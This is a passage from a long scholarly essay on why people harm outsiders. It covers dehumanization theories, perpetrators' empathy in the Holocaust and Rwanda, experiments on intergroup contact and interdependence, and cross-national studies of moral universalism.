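Many scholars think dehumanization matters more than the rest of Bandura's list. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith argues that people have strong inhibitions against killing other humans but can overcome them by thinking of someone as a subhuman creature in human form. The psychologist Nick Haslam distinguishes two kinds of dehumanization. People can deny others the qualities that separate humans from animals, such as self-control and moral sense, or deny them warmth and feeling, which makes them seem more like machines.

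Nour Kteily and colleagues measured the first kind directly in 2015. They showed Americans a drawing of an ape turning into an upright human in five stages, and asked them to place various groups on it from 0 to 100. On average, they placed Americans at about 92 and Muslims at about 78. People who gave a group lower scores were more willing to support harsh treatment of it, such as torture, even after the researchers accounted for their dislike of the group. Still, some people may have given Muslims a low score to insult them, not because they believed Muslims were less human.

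The philosopher Kate Manne thinks cruelty often depends on recognizing the victim as human. People resent, envy and punish others for being rivals, traitors or upstarts, which only humans can be. Bloom makes a similar argument about humiliation. Goldhagen describes German soldiers who arrived in a Polish town in 1940 and treated the residents politely until they learned that most of them were Jews. The soldiers then made the residents polish their boots, and beat those who were slow to tip their hats. This makes sense only if the soldiers thought the residents could show respect and feel degraded.

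The psychologist Harriet Over says that propaganda usually accuses its targets of human faults. One issue of a circular for German policemen attributed vanity, curiosity and malice to Jews and called these the traits of the perfect criminal. A member of a police battalion said after the war that he had believed all Jews were "criminals and subhumans", although calling people criminals implies that they are human beings responsible for their actions.

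Livingstone Smith accepts that dehumanizers can see their victims as human and as subhuman at the same time. He thinks this contradiction makes the victims seem monstrous, and therefore more frightening than any animal. Other defenders of the concept reply to Over that dehumanization is a matter of degree, so people can see someone as less human without denying them every human quality. These replies are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to test. If propaganda dehumanizes people both when it calls them rats and when it calls them criminals, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

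Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham (2017) tested part of the dispute by distinguishing harming someone for gain from harming someone who seems to deserve it. In surveys, people who thought victims had less capacity for thought and feeling were more supportive of sweatshops, animal experiments and drone strikes that kill civilians, but no more supportive of the death penalty or of drone strikes on terrorists. In experiments with imaginary situations, describing a stranger in dehumanizing language made participants more willing to hurt him for money, but no more willing to hurt him for behaving immorally. When participants imagined punishing someone described as less than human, they began to see him as more human. Rai and colleagues suggest that people who want to punish someone want a victim who can understand why.

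Imagined violence is a poor substitute for real violence, and nobody has tested whether the distinction holds for armed perpetrators. But the distinction fits the historical cases fairly well. Slave traders recorded their captives as quantities and profited from them, while Ohlendorf saw his victims as enemies with evil plans. Both ways of thinking can exist within one campaign. A bureaucrat who schedules trains may not think about the passengers, while a guard on one of those trains beats them out of hatred.

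Alexander Landry, Ram Orr and Kayla Mere (2022) counted words that attributed mental states to Jews in Nazi propaganda from 1927 to 1945, separating words about feeling, such as pain or fear, from words about agency, such as planning and intending. In the years before the Holocaust, Nazi writers became less likely to credit Jews with mental experiences. After the mass killing began, the writers credited Jews with more agency. Landry and colleagues suggest that the propagandists first made Jews easier to disregard and then presented them as calculating enemies.

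That sequence would make each side of the dispute partly right. However, the study measured what propagandists wrote, not what their readers believed, and it can't show that the change in language caused any deaths. Browning also found that the surviving training material for German policemen contained no guidelines preparing them to shoot unarmed women and children. The most thorough pamphlet on race appeared in 1943, after Battalion 101 had done most of its killing in the area.

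### What happened to the killers' empathy

At least some of the men in the forest seem to have felt something for the people they were shooting. Disgust at blood wouldn't explain why so many of them spared infants, or why one man stopped when he met a mother from Kassel. Others may have felt only disgust at the blood and fragments of bone on their uniforms, so their horror wasn't necessarily empathy.

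People who took part in mass killing could feel pity for a victim and still kill. The writer Primo Levi, who survived Auschwitz, described an SS man named Muhsfeld who ran a crematorium there. When prisoners clearing the gas chamber found a girl of sixteen still alive, Muhsfeld felt a moment of pity and hesitated, but then he ordered her death and left before anyone carried it out.

The policemen also cared about one another. Trapp wept, excused men who could not bear to shoot, and told his driver that if the Jews were ever avenged on earth, God have mercy on the Germans. Many of his men killed partly to avoid leaving the job to their friends. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), the philosopher Hannah Arendt argued that the Nazis deliberately exploited such feelings. Himmler, she thought, taught killers to pity themselves for the terrible things they had to see instead of thinking about what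 they did.

Some killers lacked empathy, or lost it and came to enjoy what they did. One of the battalion's lieutenants, whom Browning calls Gnade, at first rushed his men away from Minsk to avoid taking part in a killing, but later learned to enjoy killing. The guards from Helmbrechts beat Jewish prisoners when nobody required them to. Nobody can count how many people belonged in each group, but most of the men at Józefów seem to have overridden their feelings rather than lacked them.

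The German authorities treated these feelings as a practical problem. They supplied the shooters with vodka, gave the worst tasks to auxiliaries, and moved much of the killing to camps where the policemen would not see it. The SS introduced vans that killed people with exhaust gas, partly to reduce the strain on its firing squads. The authorities probably would not have done all this unless the feelings made the killing harder to carry out. In Rwanda, though, many people killed at arm's length with machetes and clubs, so distance from the victim makes killing easier but is not necessary.

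Empathy protected victims most when one person had the power to spare another. A Rwandan who pitied a particular Tutsi could hide her and say nothing. A policeman at Józefów who pitied his victim could stop shooting, but someone else would then shoot her unless many of the men refused together. Nearly all of Milgram's participants stopped when they saw others refuse, but the policemen who dropped out did so one at a time and said they were weak, which gave their comrades no reason to follow. The regime seems to have understood the danger of collective refusal, since it usually tolerated a man who said he could not shoot but, according to Browning, court-martialled those who encouraged others to refuse.

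## Do contact and mutual dependence extend empathy?

One policeman at Józefów stopped shooting when he learned that the woman in front of him came from Kassel. If discovering a tie to one victim could stop him, people who live, work or play together might be less willing to harm each other. Psychologists have tested this idea since the 1930s, but they have mostly measured prejudice (dislike or a low opinion of a group) and only occasionally empathy.

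### Allport's conditions and Sherif's summer camp

Some early results were encouraging. *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) describes a 1946 study in which white merchant seamen who had made more voyages with Black sailors had better opinions of Black people. In 1951 Morton Deutsch and Mary Evans Collins compared housing projects in Newark, where Black and white residents lived in separate buildings, with projects in New York that assigned flats regardless of race. White women in the mixed projects thought more highly of their Black neighbours.

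Allport drew on such studies in *The Nature of Prejudice*. His contact hypothesis holds that contact between groups reduces prejudice under four conditions:

1. The groups have equal status in the situation.
2. They have common goals.
3. They cooperate to reach those goals.
4. Authorities, law or custom support the contact.

A white housewife in 1950s Alabama might have seen her Black maid every day, but they did not meet as equals, so Allport would not have expected the contact to reduce her prejudice much. He thought casual contact could even make prejudice worse.

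In the summer of 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif took 22 boys, most of them eleven years old, to a camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. They came from similar white Protestant families, did not know each other, and thought it was an ordinary camp. Sherif split them into two groups that lived apart for about a week and called themselves the Eagles and the Rattlers. Bruneau and colleagues gave their own teams these names sixty years later. Sherif's groups then competed in a tournament for a trophy and pocket knives. They burned each other's flags, raided each other's cabins and no longer wanted to eat together.

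Sherif first tried contact alone. The boys ate in the same hall and watched films together, but they traded insults and threw food. He then arranged problems that neither group could solve by itself. The camp's water supply failed, and everyone had to search for the fault. The boys pooled their money to rent a film, and both groups pulled on a rope to start a stalled truck. The hostility faded over several days, not after any single task. The share of Eagles among the friends the Rattlers named rose from about 6% before these tasks to 36% afterwards. The share of Rattlers among the friends the Eagles named rose from about 8% to 23%.

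The Robbers Cave study had no comparison group. The shared tasks always came after the meals and films, so hostility may have fallen partly because the boys had grown tired of fighting. Gina Perry went through Sherif's records for her book *The Lost Boys* (2018) and concluded that his staff had stirred up the rivalry. She also describes a camp he ran in New York State the year before Robbers Cave, where the boys made friends before he divided them. They would not turn on each other even when the staff secretly damaged their belongings, and Sherif abandoned the experiment. Robbers Cave is therefore poor evidence that rival groups naturally become enemies. The failed camp suggests that earlier friendships can protect against hostility, although it is only one case.

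### From 515 studies to 27

Pettigrew and Tropp's meta-analysis combined 515 studies of 250,089 people in 38 countries. People who had more contact with an outgroup tended to be less prejudiced against it. The average correlation was about −0.21, so contact accounted for about 4% of the variation in prejudice. The correlation was stronger when contact met Allport's conditions, but contact that didn't meet them was also associated with less prejudice, so Pettigrew and Tropp concluded that the conditions help but are not essential.

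Most of these studies were surveys, which cannot easily show whether contact reduces prejudice or prejudiced people avoid contact. Pettigrew and Tropp responded that contact was also associated with less prejudice when people had no choice about it. Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, included only experiments that randomly assigned people to contact and measured the outcome at least a day after the contact began, and found 27 of them.

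Contact reduced prejudice in these experiments by an average of 0.39 standard deviations, nearly as much as in the older review, whose correlation of −0.21 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.43. But Paluck and colleagues found that larger experiments tended to report smaller effects, which can happen when small studies that find little effect go unpublished. In the three experiments with analysis plans published in advance, the average effect was 0.016, which is close to zero. Contact also improved attitudes to disabled people more than attitudes to racial, ethnic and religious groups or immigrants, where the average effect was 0.25. No experiment had tested whether contact reduces racial prejudice in people over 25, although that was the original reason for much of the research.

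Many more experiments have appeared since. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) covers only preregistered experiments, in which researchers publicly record what they will measure before they start. *Reducing Prejudice* (Clochard, 2026) includes experiments without preregistration but leaves out online contact. The table shows how much contact reduced prejudice or improved relations, in standard deviations.

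| Review | Studies | All studies | Preregistered only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 515, mostly surveys | about 0.43 | – |
| Paluck and colleagues | 27 randomized experiments | 0.39 | 0.016 |
| Lowe | 41 preregistered experiments | – | 0.08 |
| Clochard | 61 randomized experiments | 0.29 | 0.15 |

A 2024 version of Clochard's review covered 44 papers and found an average effect of 0.22. In the 2026 version, correcting for unpublished results lowers the average from 0.29 to 0.24. Lowe's figure is lower partly because he counted only the outcomes that researchers had named beforehand as the main ones. It also comes from the 25 experiments that isolated the effect of contact from anything that came with it, such as job training. An effect of 0.08 would raise the share of people who give a friendly answer from 50% to 54%. The true average for well-run programmes is probably between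 Lowe's figure and Clochard's 0.15. An effect of that size is worth having if the contact costs little, but it is much too small to end hostility.

Allport's conditions don't clearly explain which programmes work. In Lowe's review, face-to-face experiments that met all four were no more effective than the rest. Clochard found that contact with stronger common goals tended to have smaller effects, though he warns that this is only a correlation. Experiments that vary one condition give Allport more support. In Mexico, for example, supporters of opposing parties worked together on a ten-minute task, some as equals and some not. Both groups became more tolerant at first, but the effect lasted only for those who had worked as equals.

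### Football, cricket and computer classes

Contact can change how people treat the outgroup members they meet without changing how they treat the rest of that group. In the few experiments that measured both, Lowe found that the effect of contact was 0.14 to 0.20 standard deviations larger when the outcome included the people whom participants had met.

In *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, Mousa (2020) randomly assigned Christians displaced by the Islamic State to all-Christian football teams or to teams that also had Muslim players. The league lasted two months, according to J-PAL's *Improving Tolerance through Soccer in Post-ISIS Iraq*. Six months after it ended, Christians from mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims. They were also more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship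 award, so the effect extended to Muslims who had not been their teammates. But it did not extend much beyond football, as Mousa found no substantial effect on whether they went to a mixed social event or visited a restaurant in Mosul, a mainly Muslim city.

Lowe's *Types of Contact* (2021) tested whether contact between castes has different effects on teammates and opponents. From a sample of 1,261 young men in rural India, he randomly chose 800 to play in eight cricket leagues, each lasting a month, and used the rest as a comparison group. Some joined teams of their own caste and others joined mixed teams, with opponents also assigned at random. Men whose teammates all came from other castes later picked about 50% more players from other castes for a future match. Having teammates from other castes also led to more friendships across caste and less favouritism. Facing opponents from other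 castes generally reduced contact across caste, although the estimates are imprecise. Playing on mixed teams also led men to befriend and trade with players from other castes who had not been their teammates, but these effects were weaker, and all of the players belonged to the same village networks.

Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren ran an experiment in Kaduna, a Nigerian city with a history of riots between Christians and Muslims. They recruited 849 young men from both religions and offered most of them 16 weeks of computer training, in classes that were either mixed or all of one religion. Mixed classes did not measurably reduce prejudice. In games with real money, men from mixed classes discriminated less against the other religion than men from single-religion classes did. But this seems to be because the single-religion classes made men discriminate more than those who took no class.

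These experiments fit Levine's finding that Manchester United supporters stopped to help an injured Liverpool fan when they thought of themselves as football fans. A Christian who plays with Muslims may come to see them as fellow footballers, but that shared identity does not include a Muslim who runs a restaurant.

### Learning to feel for outsiders

Empathy and attitudes toward a group can change independently. Another meta-analysis, *How does intergroup contact reduce prejudice?* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2008), found that contact seems to reduce prejudice partly by making people less anxious about the other group and partly by increasing empathy and perspective-taking. Better knowledge of the group seemed to matter less. Much of this evidence is also correlational, so it does not establish which change came first.

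*Brain imaging study suggests that interactions with other cultures can reverse racial ingroup biases* (Ellwood, 2022) describes how Yuqing Zhou and colleagues tested 35 white students from North America and Western Europe who were studying in Beijing. The students looked at white and Asian faces, some in pain and some neutral, while the researchers measured the magnetic fields produced by their brain activity. Students who had been in China for 2 to 4 weeks showed stronger brain responses to pain on white faces, while those who had been there for 6 to 36 weeks showed stronger responses to pain on Asian faces.

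The two groups had similar implicit attitudes towards Asians and identified equally with their own race. Students who had stayed longer were also better at recognizing pain on Asian faces than on white ones, and the researchers suspect they had learned to read those expressions. If so, the change was partly in cognitive empathy, which may have led to the stronger brain response. The study compared different people instead of following the same students over time, and the samples were small. Students who stayed for months may also have been more interested in China from the start.

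In *How learning shapes the empathic brain*, Hein, Engelmann and colleagues (2016) assigned the experience at random. Forty Swiss men watched a Swiss man and a man of Balkan descent receive painful shocks. People from the Balkans are a large minority in Switzerland, and news reports often portray them as a problem. As expected, the participants' left anterior insula responded more to the Swiss man's pain than to the other man's.

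Each participant then faced 20 shocks himself. Before each one, another man could give up five Swiss francs to cancel it, and he did so 15 times. Half the participants believed this helper had a Balkan name, and the other half believed he had a Swiss one. Afterwards they watched two new men, again one Swiss and one Balkan, receive shocks. The insula response to the Balkan man's pain had risen among participants with a Balkan helper, while the original bias remained among those with a Swiss helper. The new Balkan man had not helped anyone, so the change had spread from the helper to another member of his group.

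Hein and colleagues explain this by surprise, which they calculate with a standard formula from research on learning:

*δ = α(λ − V)*

Here *V* is how much good a participant expects of the other man, and *λ* is what the participant gets, which they set at 54 for help and 6 for no help. The learning rate, *α*, is 0.3. Suppose a participant starts with an expectation of 40 for a Swiss helper and 20 for a Balkan one. The first act of help produces a surprise of 0.3 × (54 − 40) = 4.2 from the Swiss helper and 0.3 × (54 − 20) = 10.2 from the Balkan one. The participant then expects 30.2 of the Balkan helper, so the next act produces a smaller surprise of about 7.1. This matches their finding that brain responses to the first two acts of help best predicted how much the insula's response to a Balkan man's pain would rise.

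Only 20 men had a Balkan helper, and the earlier doubts about inferring feeling from insula activity apply here. Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, says in Neuroscience News that the effect lasts for at least twenty minutes and that nobody knows what happens after that. Under the same formula, a participant who expected a good deal of an outsider and got no help would lower his opinion, so a few bad experiences might undo the good ones.

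### Needing each other

The men in the scanner had met an outsider and also needed him, because only he could spare them a shock. Interdependence means each side needs something the other can give or withhold, such as goods, skilled work or protection. Neighbours often have contact without interdependence, and people can depend on a trading partner abroad whom they have never met.

Böhm and colleagues' formula can show why interdependence prevents harm even when people feel little for each other. Suppose a shopkeeper can cheat an outsider to gain a dollar, and the outsider loses *L* dollars. She gives weight *γ* to his losses. If she also depends on him, each dollar he loses costs her *s* dollars later, because he buys less from her or stops dealing with her. Cheating benefits her only if

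*1 > (s + γ)L*

If *γ* is 0.1 and *s* is 0.4, she holds back whenever he would lose more than two dollars. If he moves his business elsewhere, *s* falls to zero, and she holds back only if he would lose more than ten. While they are trading, an observer cannot tell how much of her restraint comes from concern rather than self-interest.

Dependence can also increase *γ*. Someone who needs a partner has a reason to notice what the partner wants and feels, and according to Zaki, people empathize more when they have a reason to. If the partner keeps his side of the bargain, each favour may increase empathy, as the cancelled shocks did in Zurich. Because people keep track of alliances, they may also start to treat a regular partner as a member of their own group.

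Arkadev Ghosh tested this in a factory in West Bengal, in an experiment that Lowe describes. He randomly assigned Hindu workers to all-Hindu teams or to teams that included Muslims. Some teams worked on an assembly line, which required constant coordination, and others did tasks that required little. Mixing reduced output on the assembly line but not elsewhere. Yet the assembly line was also where Hindus' attitudes to Muslims tended to improve. Having to overcome the friction may have helped, or people may learn more about colleagues they can't ignore. Employers would have little reason to mix such teams, since they would lose output.

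Trade may have similar effects over much longer periods. In 2013 the economist Saumitra Jha compared Indian towns that had been medieval trading ports with other towns. Muslims dominated Indian Ocean shipping, so Hindu merchants in the ports needed them and could not easily replace them or seize what they offered. Between 1850 and 1950, the former ports were about five times less prone to riots between Hindus and Muslims. People in societies with more market trade also tend to treat strangers more fairly in experiments, though neither pattern proves that trade made anyone more empathic.

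### When neighbours kill

Hutu and Tutsi lived on the same hills, spoke the same language and often married each other, yet in 1994 some Hutu killed neighbours and relatives by marriage, under pressure from officials, militias and one another. In Bosnia, about 12% of marriages in the late 1980s crossed ethnic lines. The war of 1992–95 killed around 100,000 people, and some prisoners in Serb-run camps recognized their guards as former colleagues or schoolmates. Duško Tadić, a Serb café owner from the mainly Muslim town of Kozarac, had many Muslim friends before the war. In 1997 a United Nations tribunal convicted him of crimes against humanity that included beating prisoners.

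These cases show that friendship, marriage and shared daily life are not enough to prevent mass killing. Such ties still had some effect, since they also led people to hide neighbours and relatives. But a personal tie usually gives someone a reason to spare one person, not to oppose the whole campaign. War can also reverse the incentives. A neighbour who was once a useful customer now has a house to loot, and anyone who protects him may be killed.

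In *Ethnic Conflict and Civic Life* (2002), the political scientist Ashutosh Varshney compared three riot-prone Indian cities with three peaceful ones that had similar proportions of Muslims. In the peaceful cities, Hindus and Muslims belonged to the same business associations, trade unions and political parties. When politicians or rumours threatened to start a riot, members could respond through these organizations, and many would have lost money if violence broke out. Visiting each other's homes and letting children play together helped keep the peace in villages but was not enough in cities. Peace may also make joint associations easier to maintain, so some of the influence probably runs the other way.

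### Friendship between unequal groups

Friendly contact can also mislead the weaker group into expecting fairer treatment than it gets. In *The Irony of Harmony* (2009), Tamar Saguy, Nicole Tausch, John Dovidio and Felicia Pratto randomly divided students into two groups and let one decide how to share out course credits. Beforehand, the groups talked about either what they had in common or their differences. Members of the weaker group expected a fairer share after talking about what they had in common, but the stronger group favoured itself just as much after either conversation.

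The same researchers surveyed Arab citizens of Israel. Those with more Jewish friends were more likely to see Jews as fair, and those who saw Jews as fair were less supportive of efforts to make the two groups more equal. In 2020 Tabea Hässler and colleagues reported a similar pattern among 12,997 people in 69 countries. Members of advantaged groups tended to support change towards equality more if they had more contact with disadvantaged groups, while members of disadvantaged groups tended to support it less if they had more contact with advantaged ones. Surveys can't prove that contact caused either difference. But if it did, contact may make powerful people care more about the weak while making the weak less likely to demand protection that doesn't depend on the powerful caring about them.

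### One-sided dependence and dependence that ends

Needing someone doesn't lead to restraint if he cannot refuse. Spanish colonists on Hispaniola depended completely on Taíno miners but could force them to work, so the colonists met their need by raiding for more captives. In the shopkeeper's formula, *s* measures what the other person can make her lose by withdrawing, not how useful he is to her.

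In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined rational creatures living among us but too weak ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought humanity would oblige us to treat these creatures gently, but that we would not be under "any restraint of justice" towards them. They would have to rely on *γ* alone. He said this was plainly our situation with regard to animals, and that Europeans' great superiority over the Indians had tempted them to think they were in the same situation with regard to the Indians.

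Dependence can also end. The Māori who landed sick on the Chatham Islands in 1835 needed the Moriori to nurse them, but they took the islands once they had recovered. Longer dependence can end too. The economists Sascha Becker and Luigi Pascali studied more than a thousand German cities over six centuries. The Catholic Church banned Christians from lending at interest, which left much of the business to Jews. After the Reformation, Protestants could lend money too, and attacks on Jews became more common in Protestant areas relative to Catholic ones. The change was larger in cities where Jews had already been moneylenders, which suggests that Protestant teaching was not the only cause.

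In the Indian ports, by contrast, Europeans had broken Muslim control of overseas trade two centuries before the period in which Jha found fewer riots. The merchants who had needed each other were long dead, so their personal feelings can't explain the lower number of riots. Jha attributes it to the customs and organizations they had built to share the profits of trade, which kept bringing Hindus and Muslims together after the original reason for them had gone.

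## How much does the scope of moral concern differ between societies?

Customs can outlive the people who started them, as they did in India's old trading ports, so societies with different histories may teach their members to care about different people. Economists have tried to measure these differences by asking people around the world how they would divide the same imaginary sum of money.

### How to score a split

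Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, surveyed 63,788 people in 60 countries, mostly by telephone. Each respondent divided an imaginary $1,000, converted to local currency and adjusted for local incomes, between two other people with the same standard of living. In two of the questions, one recipient was a random stranger from the respondent's own country and the other was someone closer, such as a relative, a friend or a person of the same religion. In the third, one was a random compatriot and the other a random person from anywhere in the world.

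The score is the percentage that goes to the more distant person. Suppose a woman in Brazil gives $700 to a friend and $300 to a Brazilian stranger, which scores 30. She then gives $550 to someone of her own religion and $450 to a stranger, which scores 45, so her domestic score is the average, 37.5. She gives $600 of the last $1,000 to a Brazilian and $400 to a foreigner, so her foreign score is 40. Her overall score is the average of 37.5 and 40, or about 39. A universalist scores 50, and someone who always gives everything to the closer person scores 0.

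The score reflects only how she weighs the two people against each other. If α and γ are again her weights on the closer person and the stranger, and an extra dollar means less to someone who already has more, the score is

*100 × γ / (α + γ)*

A person with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gets a score of 30, and so does a person with weights of 0.07 and 0.03. The second person would give up far less of her own money for anybody, but the survey can't measure this difference because respondents don't give up anything.

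Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann (2021), in *Moral Universalism*, tried an earlier version on 6,591 Americans, who divided imaginary money and "trust points" between strangers and members of many different groups. On average they gave about 62 out of every 100 to the closer person. Some people favoured their own side much more than others did, and they tended to do so whichever group was involved. Differences between people explained 31% of the variation in answers, compared with 8% for differences between groups. Using imaginary money doesn't seem to have affected the answers much. When 273 people divided imaginary and real money a week apart, their answers correlated at 0.50, about the same as when another 79 people divided real money twice (0.45).

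Universalists donate no more in total than other people, and may donate slightly less, but they divide their donations differently. For each extra dollar out of 100 that people gave to strangers, they donated 4.9% less to local religious organizations and 0.9% more to global charities. Universalists also had fewer friends and felt lonelier, as some philosophers who stress community had predicted. This may be because they put less effort into close relationships, or because people with few friends have less reason to favour friends over strangers.

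### Sixty countries

Country averages in the global survey ran from about 26 in China, India and Israel to 46 in Ethiopia, so people in every country favoured those closer to them. Richer countries scored slightly lower (*r* = −0.24), although psychologists had often assumed that rich Western countries were unusually universalist. Ethiopia, Zambia, Nigeria and Zimbabwe had the four highest averages.

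A person's country only weakly predicts how universalist they are, accounting for 8.4% of the variation in scores. Some of the rest is measurement error, but people in the same country clearly differ a great deal. About a quarter of all respondents divided the money equally, and 6% always gave everything to the closer person.

Some of the traits that go with universalism in the West have the opposite association elsewhere:

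| Respondents | Rich Western countries | Low- and middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Older people | less universalist | less universalist |
| Men | less universalist | less universalist |
| People with higher incomes | slightly less universalist | slightly less universalist |
| Religious people | less universalist | less universalist, but by a smaller margin |
| College graduates | more universalist | less universalist |
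| People in big cities | more universalist | less universalist |

The differences by age, sex and religion are small. Across the whole sample, an 80-year-old scored about 4.7 points lower than a 20-year-old, men scored 2.1 points lower than women, and religious people scored 1.2 points lower than others. The results for education and cities matter more, because they are evidence against the idea that schooling or city life widens concern everywhere.

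### Favouritism in 42 nations

Romano and colleagues found much less variation between nations when they studied cooperation. Each of their 18,411 participants had ten units of money, usually imaginary, and decided how many to give to a partner, who would receive double. The partner had the same choice. Participants made 12 of these decisions, with partners from their own nation, partners from other nations and partners of unknown nationality.

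In all 42 nations, people gave more to compatriots, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The average gap was small (*d* = 0.22), and came from favouring compatriots rather than penalizing foreigners. Favouritism varied about ten times as much between individuals within a nation as between nations.

Both studies found favouritism nearly everywhere and disagree only about how much its strength varies. Their different tasks may explain the disagreement. In Cappelen's survey, giving more to a compatriot leaves less for a foreigner, so respondents have to decide who matters more. In Romano's game, players give up their own money to one partner at a time and can treat everyone well or everyone badly. A player who keeps almost everything shows hardly any favouritism, whatever she thinks of foreigners. Players also expected compatriots to be more cooperative, so their choices partly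 reflect whom they trusted. Romano and colleagues suggest that dividing money between two other people may produce different results.

Nations differed in how much people gave to partners in general, from 34% of their units in Japan to 49% in Bolivia. The preference for compatriots seems widespread, while generosity towards strangers varies more from country to country. Neither study supports the idea that whole societies have stopped favouring their own groups.

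### Larger circles and larger totals

The moral expansiveness scale, which Charlie Crimston and colleagues introduced in 2016, covers a much wider range of beings. People place 30 entities, including relatives, refugees, murderers, chimpanzees and trees, in one of four zones. Each entity scores 3 in the inner circle of concern, 2 in the outer circle, 1 on the fringes and 0 outside the boundary, for a total between 0 and 90. Unlike the money questions, the scale lets people raise their score by caring more about everything, so the total reflects both how widely their concern extends and how much concern they have overall.

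*Moral expansiveness around the world* (Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues, 2023) compared 36 countries and found that moral circles tended to be smaller where people trusted others less, thought society was breaking down and perceived more economic inequality. These are associations with people's perceptions, and a narrow moral circle could itself make someone less trusting. But they fit the earlier evidence that a sense of threat can make people less willing to care about outsiders.

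How far people's concern reaches, as distinct from how much concern they have, is also related to their political views. In Cappelen's survey, universalists were more in favour of reducing inequality, helping the world's poor and accepting immigrants. These links were modest in rich Western countries, about half as strong in other rich countries, and almost absent in poorer ones.

*Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (Waytz, Iyer and colleagues, 2019) compared liberals and conservatives in more detail. Conservatives identified more with their country (*r* = 0.28) and less with all humanity (*r* = −0.34) than liberals did. They also reported more love for their families, but the correlation was only 0.065, so political views explained less than half a percent of the variation.

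The study's best-known result is a pair of heat maps. Participants saw 16 rings, with immediate family at the centre and everything in existence at the edge, and clicked on the ring that marked the extent of their moral circle. The instructions said that choosing a ring included all the rings inside it, so someone who clicked on the ring for all mammals was also counting her family, friends and compatriots. Liberals' clicks clustered further out than conservatives' did. Many people who shared the maps online misread this as proof that liberals care more about animals, or even rocks, than about their own families.

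In another task, participants divided a fixed number of points among the rings, so giving more to one ring meant giving less to another. Conservatives gave a larger share to humans. When Waytz and colleagues removed the limit on points, liberals still gave a somewhat larger share to nonhumans, but there was no reliable difference in how many points humans received. Liberals also have ingroups. In *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, Voelkel and Brandt (2018) ran two experiments with 958 people and found that both liberals and conservatives endorsed moral values more strongly when the people affected were on their own side.

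### Kin, Church and market

One explanation for the differences between societies is how families are organized. In a village where a clan provides land, work, loans and protection, people gain most from being loyal to relatives and have little need to treat outsiders fairly. Where people live in small households and marry outsiders, they depend more on people who aren't kin, so rules that apply to everyone become more useful. In 2019 Benjamin Enke tested this idea with anthropologists' records of how societies traditionally organized marriage, residence and descent. He found that people whose ancestors had tighter kinship systems tended to trust outsiders less and hold more communal moral values.

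In 2019, Jonathan Schulz, Joseph Henrich and colleagues argued that the medieval Church had loosened kinship in Western Europe. From late antiquity onwards, the Western Church banned marriage between ever more distant relatives, reaching sixth cousins by the eleventh century. Clans that had kept land and loyalty together by marrying their own members gradually broke up. The researchers found that populations with longer exposure to the Western Church before 1500 had weaker kinship ties and tended to be more individualistic and more willing to trust and help strangers. The pattern appeared between European regions as well as between countries. In Italy, people donated less blood, which usually goes to strangers, in provinces where more cousins had married in the twentieth century.

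Markets may have a similar effect, because people who buy food from strangers need rules for dealing with them. In a 2010 study, Henrich and colleagues ran experiments in 15 societies, from Hadza foragers in Tanzania to a small town in Missouri. People divided money with an anonymous person, and those in societies that bought more of their food tended to offer more. In a society that bought all its food, the expected offer was about 10 to 20 percentage points higher than in one that bought none. However, the anonymous person came from the participant's own community, so the results don't show that people in market societies give foreigners the same weight as compatriots.

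Cappelen's team checked several explanations against their country averages:

| Feature of the country | Correlation with universalism | After accounting for income |
|---|---|---|
| Tight kinship among ancestors | −0.18 | −0.42 |
| More cousin marriage today | −0.32 | −0.44 |
| Larger share of Christians | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| More irrigation in ancestral farming | −0.33 | −0.38 |
| More democratic government | 0.22 | 0.42 |

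Irrigation appears in the table because farmers who share canals depend heavily on their neighbours, which may tie their loyalties to the local group. Democracy may widen concern by giving people practice making decisions with citizens outside their own group.

All five correlations have the sign that the theories predict, but they are weak evidence about causes. The 60 countries are not independent tests, because neighbouring countries often share a religion, a way of farming and a family system. The link with kinship is statistically significant only after the researchers account for income. The medieval Western Church never shaped the four most universalist countries, so its marriage rules can't be the whole explanation. Romano and colleagues found that neither kinship nor exposure to the Church predicted how strongly people favoured compatriots, although exposure to the Church did predict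 how much people gave to partners in general. The Church theory may therefore explain kindness to strangers better than it explains favouritism.

To get closer to a cause, Cappelen and colleagues compared people of different ages within the same country. Those who had spent more of their lives under democracy were slightly more universalist, and so were migrants from more democratic countries. But the result for age groups is not statistically significant without a correction for apparent mistakes. In 11% of decisions, respondents gave less to the closer person, and many of them seem to have mixed up the two recipients, so the researchers reversed the answers of the clearest cases, about 7% of respondents. Most of the other findings hardly change without this correction.

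The strange answers also suggest a wider problem with using a measure from Western universities around the world. The researchers tested the questions beforehand in Brazil, Spain, Tanzania and Turkey, but they compared imaginary splits with splits of real money only in the United States. The idea of a "random stranger from anywhere in the world" may puzzle a farmer who has never given to a global charity, though it may be familiar to people who do. The questions also don't measure hospitality, and a herder who would give the last of his food to a traveller at his door may still see no reason to send half his money to someone he will never meet.

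### Owing more to one's own

People with low scores often seem to be acting on a moral belief. Cappelen's team asked half the respondents what they would do and told the other half to answer as if they were doing what was morally right. The second group gave the closer person only 0.6 percentage points less. Telling people to assume that both recipients were equally good made no significant difference either, so they probably weren't just assuming that their own people deserved more.

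Chinese philosophers were arguing about this belief more than two thousand years ago. Mozi, who lived in the fifth century BC, taught impartial care, or caring about other people's families and states as one does about one's own. He blamed war and theft on partiality. He argued that a ruler attacks another state because he cares only about his own, and that he would not attack a state he regarded as his own.

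Mozi's followers, the Mohists, also had an argument meant to persuade people who favor their own relatives and friends. Suppose a man has to leave for a war from which he may not return, and must entrust his parents and children to one of two friends. One cares impartially and would treat the man's family as his own, while the other looks after only his own relatives. The Mohists said that even someone who mocks impartial care would choose the first friend. But the argument leaves out a third option, someone who is especially loyal to his friends. The man would do better to choose him, because if food ran short, an impartial friend might share it with the whole town.

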